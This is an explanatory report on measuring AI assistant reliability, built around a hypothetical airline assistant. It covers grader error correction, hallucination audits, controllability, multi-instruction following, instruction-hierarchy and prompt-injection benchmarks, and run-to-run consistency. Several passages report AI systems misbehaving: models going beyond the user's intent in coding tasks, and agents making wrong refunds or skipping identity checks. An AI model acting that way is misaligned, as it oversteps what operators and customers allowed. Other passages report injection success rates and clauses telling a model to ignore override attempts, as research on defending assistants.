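None of these percentages predicts how often the airline's assistant will fail, because the questions are deliberately hard and the models answer from memory, whereas the assistant has the policy text in its context. The airline needs its own test questions and a grader whose error rate it has measured.

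### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose a grading model flags 5% of the assistant's answers as false. Staff mark a sample by hand and find that the grader catches 90% of false answers (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 97% of true ones (its specificity). If the real share of false answers is *r*, the grader flags

flagged share = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Solving for *r* gives

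r = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) ≈ 0.023

The real rate is about 2.3%, less than half of the 5% that the grader flagged. Of 10,000 answers, about 230 would be false and 9,770 true. The grader would catch 207 of the false ones and wrongly flag 293 of the true ones, for a total of 500 flags. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

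The correction depends on the quality of the hand-marked sample. If specificity were 96%, the corrected rate would be 1.2%, and at 95% it would be zero. A sample of a hundred true answers is too small to distinguish these cases. The sample must also resemble the answers in use, because a grader that performs well on questions about lounges may do worse on questions about refunds.

When failures are rare, false alarms outnumber correct flags. If the assistant gave wrong advice in 0.2% of refund conversations, the most the airline will tolerate, this grader would flag about 3.2% of all refund conversations, and about one flag in eighteen would be correct. Staff would have to read the flagged conversations before counting any failures, and read some unflagged ones to find out what the grader misses.

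Benchmark scores also depend on the grader. When Artificial Analysis moved several of its checks to a new grading model in August 2026, most models' scores on its main index changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Differences of a point or two between models on such an index therefore deserve little weight.

### Audits of news answers

Audits test the products that people use. For the BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The broadcasters worked in 14 languages, and their journalists assessed 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact.

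They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini did much worse than the others overall, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. All four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot gave the date he died in the same answer. Of the answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with the quotes' accuracy.

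The 45% includes true answers with poor sources or too little context, so it is not a hallucination rate. The 20% is closer to a measure of truth. The broadcasters also began each question by asking the assistant to use their material where possible. Few members of the public would do this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing errors. The journalists may also have been strict, because they were judging how a potential competitor had handled their own organisations' work.

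Of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters added, the assistants refused to answer only 17 (0.5%). Models abstain much more on AA-Omniscience, but there they are instructed to abstain when unsure. An operator should therefore measure abstention with its own system prompt rather than rely on a benchmark's figure.

The BBC had run a similar study six months earlier. Between the two studies, the share of answers with significant issues in the BBC's own results fell from 51% to 37%, even though three of the four assistants had been switched from paid to free versions. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance with samples of 362 and 237 answers.

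These figures now describe models several generations old. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) was still citing them in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and no repeat on the same scale seems to have appeared. A smaller test by the US broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard was more favourable. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that they put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, and the chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Challenging a false premise is a narrower task than reporting the news accurately, so the result does not show that the problems of 2025 have gone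 away.

### An audit of hospital summaries

Hospital records allow a stricter test of faithfulness, because every statement in a summary should be supported by the patient's notes. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues about a summary tool from Epic, a supplier of hospital record software. The tool produced 706 summaries in a group of seven hospitals. The researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into single facts and looked for hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared its results with physicians' judgements on five, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts, or about seven per summary.

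Yesil Science should not treat every flagged fact as fabricated, because the detector makes errors. It agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 facts and disagreed on nine. Overall agreement does not show the detector's sensitivity or specificity. Assuming it performed equally well elsewhere, the true fabrication rate would be about 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms and about 15% if all were misses. Five summaries are also too few to show how well the detector works for unusual patients.

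Other researchers have found much lower rates. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of those serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. Likely explanations for the gap are the different tasks and systems, and the use of clinicians instead of a detector. The different units do not explain it, since a sentence can contain several facts and so has more chances to be wrong. A hospital choosing a tool could not assume that either hallucination rate would apply to its own use.

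A test that checks each stated fact cannot find what a summary left out. The summaries in the Epic study drew on only 5.8% of the available notes on average. Asgari and colleagues counted omissions separately and found more of them (3.45%) than hallucinations. In a smaller hospital pilot described by epocrates, a medical reference service, missing information was the most common problem (25%), while made-up content was rare (2%). The airline's definition of wrong refund advice also misses omissions. It covers replies that contradict the policy, but not a reply that correctly says a customer can claim and never mentions the deadline.

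## Measuring how far users and operators can control outputs

The airline could measure how well it controls its assistant by counting the instructions the assistant fails to follow, but this count would not show whether different wording would have worked, or whether an instruction that worked today would also work for customers who open the conversation differently. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, has definitions that separate these questions.

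### Reachable and controllable sets

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, treat dialogue with a generative model as a control process. The dialogue starts from an initial prompt *x*₀. On each turn the user or operator supplies an input *u*, such as an instruction or a correction, and the model φ produces the next output from everything so far:

xₜ = φ(xₜ₋₁, …, x₀; uₜ₋₁, …, u₀)

A readout function *h* turns each output xₜ into a measured value yₜ = h(xₜ), such as a word count. The tester needs no access to the model's internals.

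Suppose the airline wants to set the length of replies between 1 and 100 words, in 20 bands of five words each. The starting prompts are customers' opening messages, the inputs are length instructions, and the readout counts words. The reachable set of an opening message contains every band that some instruction can produce from it:

R(x₀, t) = {y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ give yₜ = y}

The assistant might reach all 20 bands from the opening message "Where is my bag?" but never write fewer than 30 words in reply to a long complaint about a missed connection, whatever the instruction. The controllable set contains only the bands reachable from every opening message. Since one odd message could empty this set, Cheng and colleagues relax it to the α-controllable set, which contains the outputs reachable from at least a share 1 − α of starting prompts.

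Full control also requires the output to match the request. If the assistant writes 80 words when asked for 20, and 20 when asked for 80, both lengths are reachable, but neither request produces the length it specifies. Cheng and colleagues call this match "calibration", which here has nothing to do with stated confidence. They measure it by the average error and the correlation between requested and produced values.

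### How many samples an estimate needs

Nobody can try every opening message with every instruction, so the tester samples. For each starting prompt, the tester draws *m* inputs at random and notes which outputs appear. The method disregards outputs with a probability below a chosen threshold *p*. If there are *N* possible outputs, and δ_R is the accepted chance of missing one that matters, the tester needs

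m ≥ max(N, ln(δ_R/N) / ln(1 − p))

If an output has a probability of at least *p*, the chance that it appears in none of the *m* samples is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance that at least one of *N* such outputs is missing is therefore at most N(1 − p)ᵐ, and setting this equal to δ_R gives the second term. With a single output and δ_R = 0.05, that term reduces to the rule of three.

The second bound gives the number of starting prompts, *k*:

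k ≥ ln(ε · δ_C) / ln(1 − α)

The tester keeps only the outputs that appeared for all *k* prompts. An output that fewer than a share 1 − α of prompts can reach will survive this with a probability below (1 − α)ᵏ. Here ε limits how much of the estimated set may be there by mistake, and δ_C is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. The whole estimate holds with a probability of at least

(1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ

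For the airline's 20 bands, with *p* = 0.05, α = 0.1, and both ε and δ_C at 0.05, *k* is ln 0.0025 / ln 0.9, which rounds up to 57 opening messages. Setting δ_R at 0.05 gives 117 samples per message, but the joint confidence is only 0.95 × 0.95⁵⁷, or about 5%, because each of the 57 estimates can be wrong. With δ_R at 0.001, the airline needs 194 samples per message, about 11,000 in all, and the joint confidence rises to about 90%.

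The first bound seems conservative in practice. When Cheng and colleagues checked it on one model, the formula gave a sample size of 104, but about 40 samples were enough.

The method is much better at showing which outputs the airline can produce than which it can prevent. At *p* = 0.05, an output that appears in one sample out of a hundred counts as unreachable, but the airline tolerates wrong refund advice in only 10 conversations per 100,000. Lowering *p* to 0.0001, with only two outputs (allowed and forbidden) and δ_R at 0.001, would take about 76,000 samples per opening message and 4.3 million for all 57. The controllable set also leaves out anything that only a few openings can produce, so it would omit a forbidden refund that one message in fifty can draw out, even though the airline most needs to find that message.

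### Results for small models

In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked models to write a story at a given level of formality between 0 and 1, and a separate neural network scored the story's formality. After each attempt, they told the model the level requested and the level it had produced. They tested SmolLM3-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, which have 4 billion each. Without examples in the prompt, no model was fully controllable within five turns, and all three tended to write formally. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

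Feedback helped less than one might expect, and models often overshot. When asked for 25.65% formality, Qwen3-4B produced 12.27% and then, after feedback, 25.24%. But when asked for 96.31%, it scored between 99.62% and 99.72% on four successive attempts. Those scores were within the experiment's 10-point tolerance, but feedback no longer had any effect. Qwen3-4B mostly reworded whichever example was closest to the request, so the examples provided much of the control over its output.

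Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable share of the formality range kept growing with model size, but the correlation between requested and actual formality levelled off at around 8 billion. Without examples, the 14B model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with an expected 0.33 for random output.

Control also varied between tasks in ways that were hard to predict. Gemma3-4B could reach 80% of the requested string lengths between 1 and 10 characters, but it was not fully controllable when asked for an odd or an even number. SmolLM3-3B was not controllable on that task either. It gave the right kind of number nearly every time on average, but the average hid the fact that its success depended on the starting prompt.

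Image models had similar problems. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, the best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects, although it tended to produce more objects when asked for more (a correlation above 0.9). Models asked to put an object in a corner tended to put it in the centre. FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, met the formal definition of controllability for colour saturation because they produced the full range, but the correlation between requested and produced saturation was below 0.1. Cheng and colleagues call saturation "not controllable" in their main text, which is right in the everyday sense.

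All these language models were small, and the guarantees hold only for the starting prompts, inputs and scoring method tested. In most tests, the model always chose its most probable token. When the models sampled tokens instead, outputs were more scattered and matched requests less well, but the overall pattern was the same.

### From broad to specific requests

Cheng and colleagues varied how much of an attribute they asked for, whereas Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, varied how specific the request was. Their benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and language features, each at three levels of specificity. Level 1 specifies what to express, such as autonomy. Level 2 specifies how to express it, for example by stressing one's own choices. Level 3 requires a detail that anyone can check, such as the word "self-authored".

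They compared prompting with activation steering, which changes the model's internal values as it generates text. Two of the steering methods, PCA and DiffMean, calculate the change from statistics of those values, and a third, RePS, learns it through training. A grading model scored each answer from 0 to 4 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The three scores were combined as a harmonic mean, which one low score pulls down sharply. For Gemma-2-9B, the averages of the published scores over the three subject areas are:

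| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Prompt without examples | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| PCA | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| DiffMean | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| RePS | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

In these results, only activation steering collapsed at finer levels, though Xu and colleagues conclude more broadly that control often degrades there. At level 3, PCA and DiffMean did no better than no control, while prompting still scored near 3. The other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, showed much the same pattern, except that Llama's score for language features fell from 3.1 at level 2 to 2.1 at level 3 when the prompt had no examples. This matters to operators who rent a model from its developer, because they can usually prompt it but not alter its internal activations.

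Prompting looks much better in SteerEval than in the formality experiment, probably because the tasks differ. A prompt can easily get a model to include a word but is much less effective at setting a quantity to a particular value. SteerEval also tested only one concept at a time in a single turn, and conditions are harder in real use.

### Many instructions at once

A system prompt usually contains many instructions, and a good reply follows all of them. If a model follows each of *k* instructions with probability *r*, and its failures are independent, it follows them all with probability *r*ᵏ. A model that follows each of 20 instructions 99% of the time therefore follows all 20 only 82% of the time. The airline tolerates a broken instruction on length, tone or topic in 1% of conversations, so an assistant given 20 such instructions must follow each one 99.95% of the time.

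*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with 1 to 12 constraints at a time, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a banned letter. Programs checked every reply. GPT-5.5 did best, but it met all the constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped below half at six, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other twelve models at three or fewer.

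With eight constraints, the models on average met each one about 41% of the time but met all eight in only 5.7% of replies. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of constraints. (If every model met every constraint at the same 41% rate, independent failures would mean meeting all eight in less than 0.1% of replies, so the 5.7% probably comes mostly from the strongest models and the easiest combinations.) Operators therefore gain little from choosing compatible instructions and have to make the model more reliable on each one. Asking models to plan first did not help. Letting them check their own work, or taking the best of five attempts, let them handle only one or two more constraints. Further attempts also had limited benefit for the small models in *GenCtrl*.

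The same instructions were hard for the frontier models and the small ones. Across all of Vasileva's tests, models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time and included required words 80% of the time, but got the number of paragraphs right only 40% of the time. As more constraints were added, compliance also fell fastest for those that require counting or tracking throughout the reply.

Many of Vasileva's constraints, such as writing sentences that read the same backwards, are odder than anything an airline would ask for. Some models also lost points for formatting. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer inside the required tags only 47% of the time, and otherwise the software graded its whole response. Models do better on more natural instructions. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reports that GPT-5 passed 77.9% of the expert-written dialogues in the AdvancedIF benchmark, where a reply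 must meet up to 20 criteria, as judged by a grading model.

Other tests confirm that the number of instructions matters more than how they are presented. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that a formula based only on the number of instructions could predict how often models followed all of them, with an error of about 10%. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Kutomanov, 2026) varied the format of 10 to 160 rules and placed them in either the system prompt or the user's message. By 80 rules, almost no reply from any of the five models tested followed every rule, whatever the format or placement. The 2025 benchmark IFScale asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 given words. Given all 500, the best model included 68% of them.

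### Long conversations

Instructions can also lose their effect as a conversation goes on. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, took constraints from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. With one constraint from the start, average accuracy across 11 models fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. With three constraints, it fell by 38% when all three were there from the start and by 63% when they were introduced one after another.

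Ten of the eleven models had openly available weights, and most were small. The accuracy of the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by up to 12% with a single constraint and 40% when constraints accumulated. Replacing an old constraint with a new one brought accuracy back to its original level, so conversation length alone does not explain the decline. The grading model probably made all the scores too low, since it accepted only 88% of answers that other models had written to comply with the constraints, but that alone would not make scores fall from turn to turn.

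Strong models usually follow all their instructions in short conversations. *CAPITU* (2026) added instructions over three turns in Brazilian Portuguese. Gemini 3 Pro followed all of them in 95% of conversations, GPT-5 in 90% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 87%. Most conversations with an airline are probably closer to three turns than to fifty.

Customers also reveal what they want bit by bit. A customer might ask for a flight to Toronto, then mention a child, and then a wheelchair. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models did worse when a request arrived in pieces than when they had it in full at the start. Performance fell most on database queries and actions, and least on summaries. Models that did better with the full request were not always more robust when it came in pieces, so the airline could not judge from a test of single questions how its assistant handles such a customer.

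### When the user and the operator disagree

An operator also needs its instructions to prevail when a customer asks for something they forbid. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above the user's messages and the user's messages above text returned by tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI say this training is difficult, partly because a model can learn to refuse too much as a shortcut. In early 2025, *Control Illusion* (2025) found that six leading models could not reliably prioritize the system prompt, even in simple conflicts over formatting.

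Newer models are much better at this, but they vary widely. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, ran 32 model configurations through conflicts between the system prompt and the user, and between the user and text from a tool. In some, the user asked openly for a forbidden word. In others, the request was indirect, such as asking for "a couple of examples" when the word "example" was forbidden. These are some of the results:

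| Model | System prompt upheld against user | User's request upheld against tool text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

As with the small models, success depended heavily on the task. On average, models stayed within permitted topics 97% of the time and obeyed a ban on one particular tool 90% of the time, but they obeyed a ban on all tools only 53% of the time. An airline that wants to switch off all the assistant's tools during an outage should therefore remove them in the software instead of telling the model not to use them.

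Compliance also depended on the wording of the system prompt. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, average compliance rose from 78% to 93%. Also requiring an exact refusal text lowered it to 85%, partly because the model then had two requirements to meet. Qwen3 235B still improved with the stricter version, but DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 89% to 41%, so operators have to test the wording on the model they use.

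*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models and found that some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and some showed no effect of where the instruction came from. Size seems to help here too, since larger models in the Gemma 4 family gave the system prompt more weight. Training can also strengthen the hierarchy. OpenAI reports that training GPT-5 Mini on conflicting instructions raised its score on system–user conflicts from 0.84 to 0.95, but a score for how much people prefer its answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

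Deliberate attacks are a harder test than ordinary disagreement. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that about 0.05% of direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Instructions hidden in emails, webpages and other material succeeded 3.77% of the time. Because these rates are shares of attacks, the airline cannot use them to estimate monthly failures without knowing how often its customers attempt one.

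Good results with two levels of authority do not carry over to many levels. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled the instructions in each task with up to 12 levels of priority. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed only 42.7% of tasks correctly, and GPT-5.4 completed 39.4%. A task counted as correct only if the model followed every instruction that should prevail, so the low scores partly reflect the number of instructions. With that number held constant, accuracy still fell by 7 to 24 points, depending on the model, as levels and conflicts increased.

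GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at high reasoning effort. But for five of six models, shifting the priority numbers by up to three while keeping their order changed the outcome of at least 8% of tasks. An airline that lets its assistant read policy pages, staff notes and partner airlines' messages would be wise to keep the ranking of these sources short.

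Conflict tests only show which of two instructions prevails, but an agent can also do things that nobody asked for. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the model tends to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more than GPT-5.5 does. To catch such actions, the airline would need to log everything the assistant does and check whether the customer's request called for it.

### Who marks the tests

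Grading models can make control look much better than it is. In the ten-instruction tests in *When Instructions Multiply*, according to Kutomanov, a grading model marked 65.7% of replies as following every instruction, while a program checking the same requirements passed only 21.3%. The airline should therefore use programs to check whatever they can, such as length, forbidden names and tool calls.

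Grading models have particular trouble when the operator's and user's instructions conflict. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) had them compare pairs of replies and found that they tended to prefer the reply that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. On examples from one set of such conflicts, most grading models did significantly worse than random guessing. An airline that used such a model to compare two versions of its assistant might well choose the one that gives in to customers more often.

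Graders work better when asked a narrower question. McCauley and colleagues gave each grader a detailed four-level scale for one requirement, and the graders' pass or fail verdicts matched human labels on all 300 responses checked. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, which is the most the airline tolerates for broken instructions on length, tone or topic.

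## Testing whether behaviour repeats and survives changed conditions

An accurate grader can show that one reply was right. The airline also needs to know whether the next customer with the same question will get the same answer, and whether the assistant still works when that customer types in fragments or the booking system times out. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to test agents for both, using categories taken from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields.

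### The test procedure

The researchers, all at Princeton University, used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA tests general-purpose assistants, and the researchers used 165 of its questions, which require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used its airline tasks, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. An agent solves an airline task only if it leaves the database in the correct state.

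For each model and benchmark, they:

1. ran every task five times without changes, where possible at temperature zero, the setting at which the software always picks the most probable token
2. ran the tasks with five rewordings of each instruction, which GPT-4o wrote to resemble real typing, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments
3. made tool calls fail at random, for example by timing out or returning a server error
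4. changed the format of the data and tools, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM"
5. asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that its solution was correct.

A grading model also checked the logs for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) similarly combines repeated runs, rewording and tool faults.

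### Scoring repeated runs

Suppose an agent attempts a task *K* times and succeeds in a share *p̂* of the runs. The variance of a result that is either 1 or 0 is p̂(1 − p̂), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives a score for the task:

1 − p̂(1 − p̂)/0.25 = 1 − 4p̂ + 4p̂² = (2p̂ − 1)²

Outcome consistency is the average of this score over all *T* tasks:

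outcome consistency = (1/T) · Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three runs out of five and denies it in the other two. If approval is correct, the success rate *p̂* is 0.6 and the task scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 for consistency. Four successes out of five would score 0.36, and five would score 1. A task that the agent fails every time also scores 1, because the result never changes, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy beside it.

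Five runs also make an erratic agent look steadier than it is. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected score is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

An agent that succeeds half the time should score zero for consistency, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average. Five successes in a row also prove little about a single task, because the failure rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence, using the exact form of the rule of three.

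Repeated-success probability is easier to interpret. An agent with a chance *p* of success on each independent run has a probability *p*ᵏ of succeeding on all *k* runs. If *p* is 90%, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, while the chance of at least one success in eight runs is 1 − 0.1⁸, or almost 100%. The second figure suits a programmer who can try eight times and keep the best result. The first suits airline customers, because each gets one attempt and eight customers with the same question all need the right answer.

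The 43% assumes that every task has the same 90% chance of success. Suppose there are ten types of refund question. One assistant answers each type correctly 90% of the time, while another always answers nine types correctly and always gets the tenth wrong. Both are 90% accurate. The first has an outcome consistency of 0.64 and a 43% chance of answering eight customers in a row correctly on any given type. The second has a consistency of 1 and, averaged over the ten types, a 90% chance. The second is also easier to repair, since the airline can identify the tenth type and send those questions to staff. Until the airline does this, every customer with that type of question gets a wrong answer.

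For rewording, tool faults and changed formats, the researchers compare accuracy before and after the change:

robustness = min(accuracy with the change / accuracy without it, 1)

If rewording lowers accuracy from 90% to 81%, robustness is 81/90, or 0.9. This ratio can miss changes that cancel out. If an agent fails ten tasks it used to solve and solves ten it used to fail, it still scores a perfect 1, even though twenty results changed. The airline should therefore also count the tasks whose result changed.

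The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and a measure of how well confidence predicts success. Rabanser and colleagues exclude rule violations because an average could hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time.

### What the 15 models did

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA, possibly because the airline tasks have a fixed set of tools and actions, which makes it easier to behave the same way twice. All 15 models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed since.

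Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in every run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found a different pattern in 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks. Those agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order (an average consistency score of 0.87) but were less consistent in the arguments, the details they passed to the tools (0.69). The arguments for a refund tool would include the booking number and the amount, so an airline that compared only the lists of tools could miss the most expensive differences.

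Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Another possible explanation is that the formula gives a weak model the highest consistency score on tasks it fails every time. The settings may also have hidden some progress. Six of the 15 models, including several recent ones, are reasoning models whose temperature the researchers could not set to zero, so their runs may have contained extra randomness.

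Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or formats changed, but the fault test was mild. The test software made 20% of calls fail. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries, so only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have returned an error to the agent. A harsher test is needed for longer outages, such as an airline's booking system going down for an hour.

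Rewording caused more trouble. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA, where a slight misreading can send an agent to a different web search. Flawed rewordings may have caused some of the loss. The only filtering the researchers describe removed formatting and very short texts, so a rewording that dropped a detail could have stayed in. The airline can avoid this problem by testing with real customer messages.

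Calibration improved in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, but every model was still overconfident on the airline tasks. For most models, stated confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An airline could not rely on these confidence ratings to decide which conversations to pass to staff.

The newest models also broke far fewer rules, but the most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund, which the airline in this example classes as serious.

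### Faulty test items

τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues based their main results on the other 26. They also compared the two sets. Without the faulty tasks, accuracy rose substantially for all the agents, and predictability and safety improved for almost all of them. Calibration changed most, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

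Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. For consistency, the reason is probably the formula. An agent that gives the same correct answer five times scores 1 on that task, whether the key marks all five answers right or wrong. A bad answer key can therefore distort the accuracy and calibration figures without changing the consistency score. When a strong agent fails a task in every run and reports high confidence each time, the airline should check the answer key before blaming the agent.

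Removing the faulty tasks also left only 26, so each task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. Running each one five times does not give 130 independent tests.

### Whether better models make these tests redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and current models are far from that on realistic tasks, so waiting for more capable models is not enough. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate models can fail in quite different ways, as in the example of the two assistants and ten types of refund question.

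The objection has more mathematical support than this reply suggests. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so an agent with average accuracy *a* has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 90% accuracy, the consistency score can lie anywhere between 0.64 and 1. The lower limit rises to 0.96 at 99% accuracy and to 0.992 at the 99.8% that the airline requires for refund advice, where the score adds almost no information beyond accuracy.

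The pattern of failures still matters at that level. The airline tolerates 100 pieces of wrong refund advice a month, but it would want to know whether they are scattered or all concern one type of ticket. It would learn more from a list of the failures, sorted by type, than from the consistency score.

A rewording test is still needed to check robustness, even if a model scores perfectly on a fixed test. The model can solve every task as originally worded and still fail when a customer words the same request differently.

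### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Identical requests often get different answers even at temperature zero, where the software makes no random choices between tokens. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explained the main reason. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

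This happens because computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

The order in which numbers are added changes with the number of people using the server. A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch grows as the server gets busier. The software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes to keep all the chip's processors working. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers on a chip with two processors. When the batch contains one request, the processors share its sum and compute (a + b) + (c + d). When it contains four requests, each processor takes whole requests and computes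 ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results can differ in their last digits. If the two most probable tokens are nearly tied, that difference can decide which one the software picks, and all the later tokens depend on that choice.

A server would repeat its outputs if it received exactly the same requests in the same batches, but no customer controls what other customers send. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the variation in outputs is not explained by processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as many people had thought. It repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result every time.

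Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran the same requests through Llama-3.1-8B alone and then in changing batches. The answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but most diverged quickly after the first difference. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, report that changing only the load on a server altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The effect can be larger for models that reason at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the accuracy of a small reasoning model varied by up to 9% with the batch size and the number and type of chips. A gap of a few points between two models, each tested once, may therefore not reflect a real difference between them.

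Rounding would rarely cause the airline's assistant to give wrong refund advice when the right token is much more probable than the alternatives. In the earlier example, "before" had a probability of 0.98 and "after" 0.02, and a difference in the last digits will not reverse that order. The risk is greater when two answers are almost equally probable, or when an agent takes many steps and an early difference affects the later ones. A busier server can change the answers, though not necessarily for the worse, so the airline should run some of its tests at the load it expects during a storm.

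### What identical answers cost

Engineers can remove this source of variation with batch-invariant computation, which adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with a first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one.

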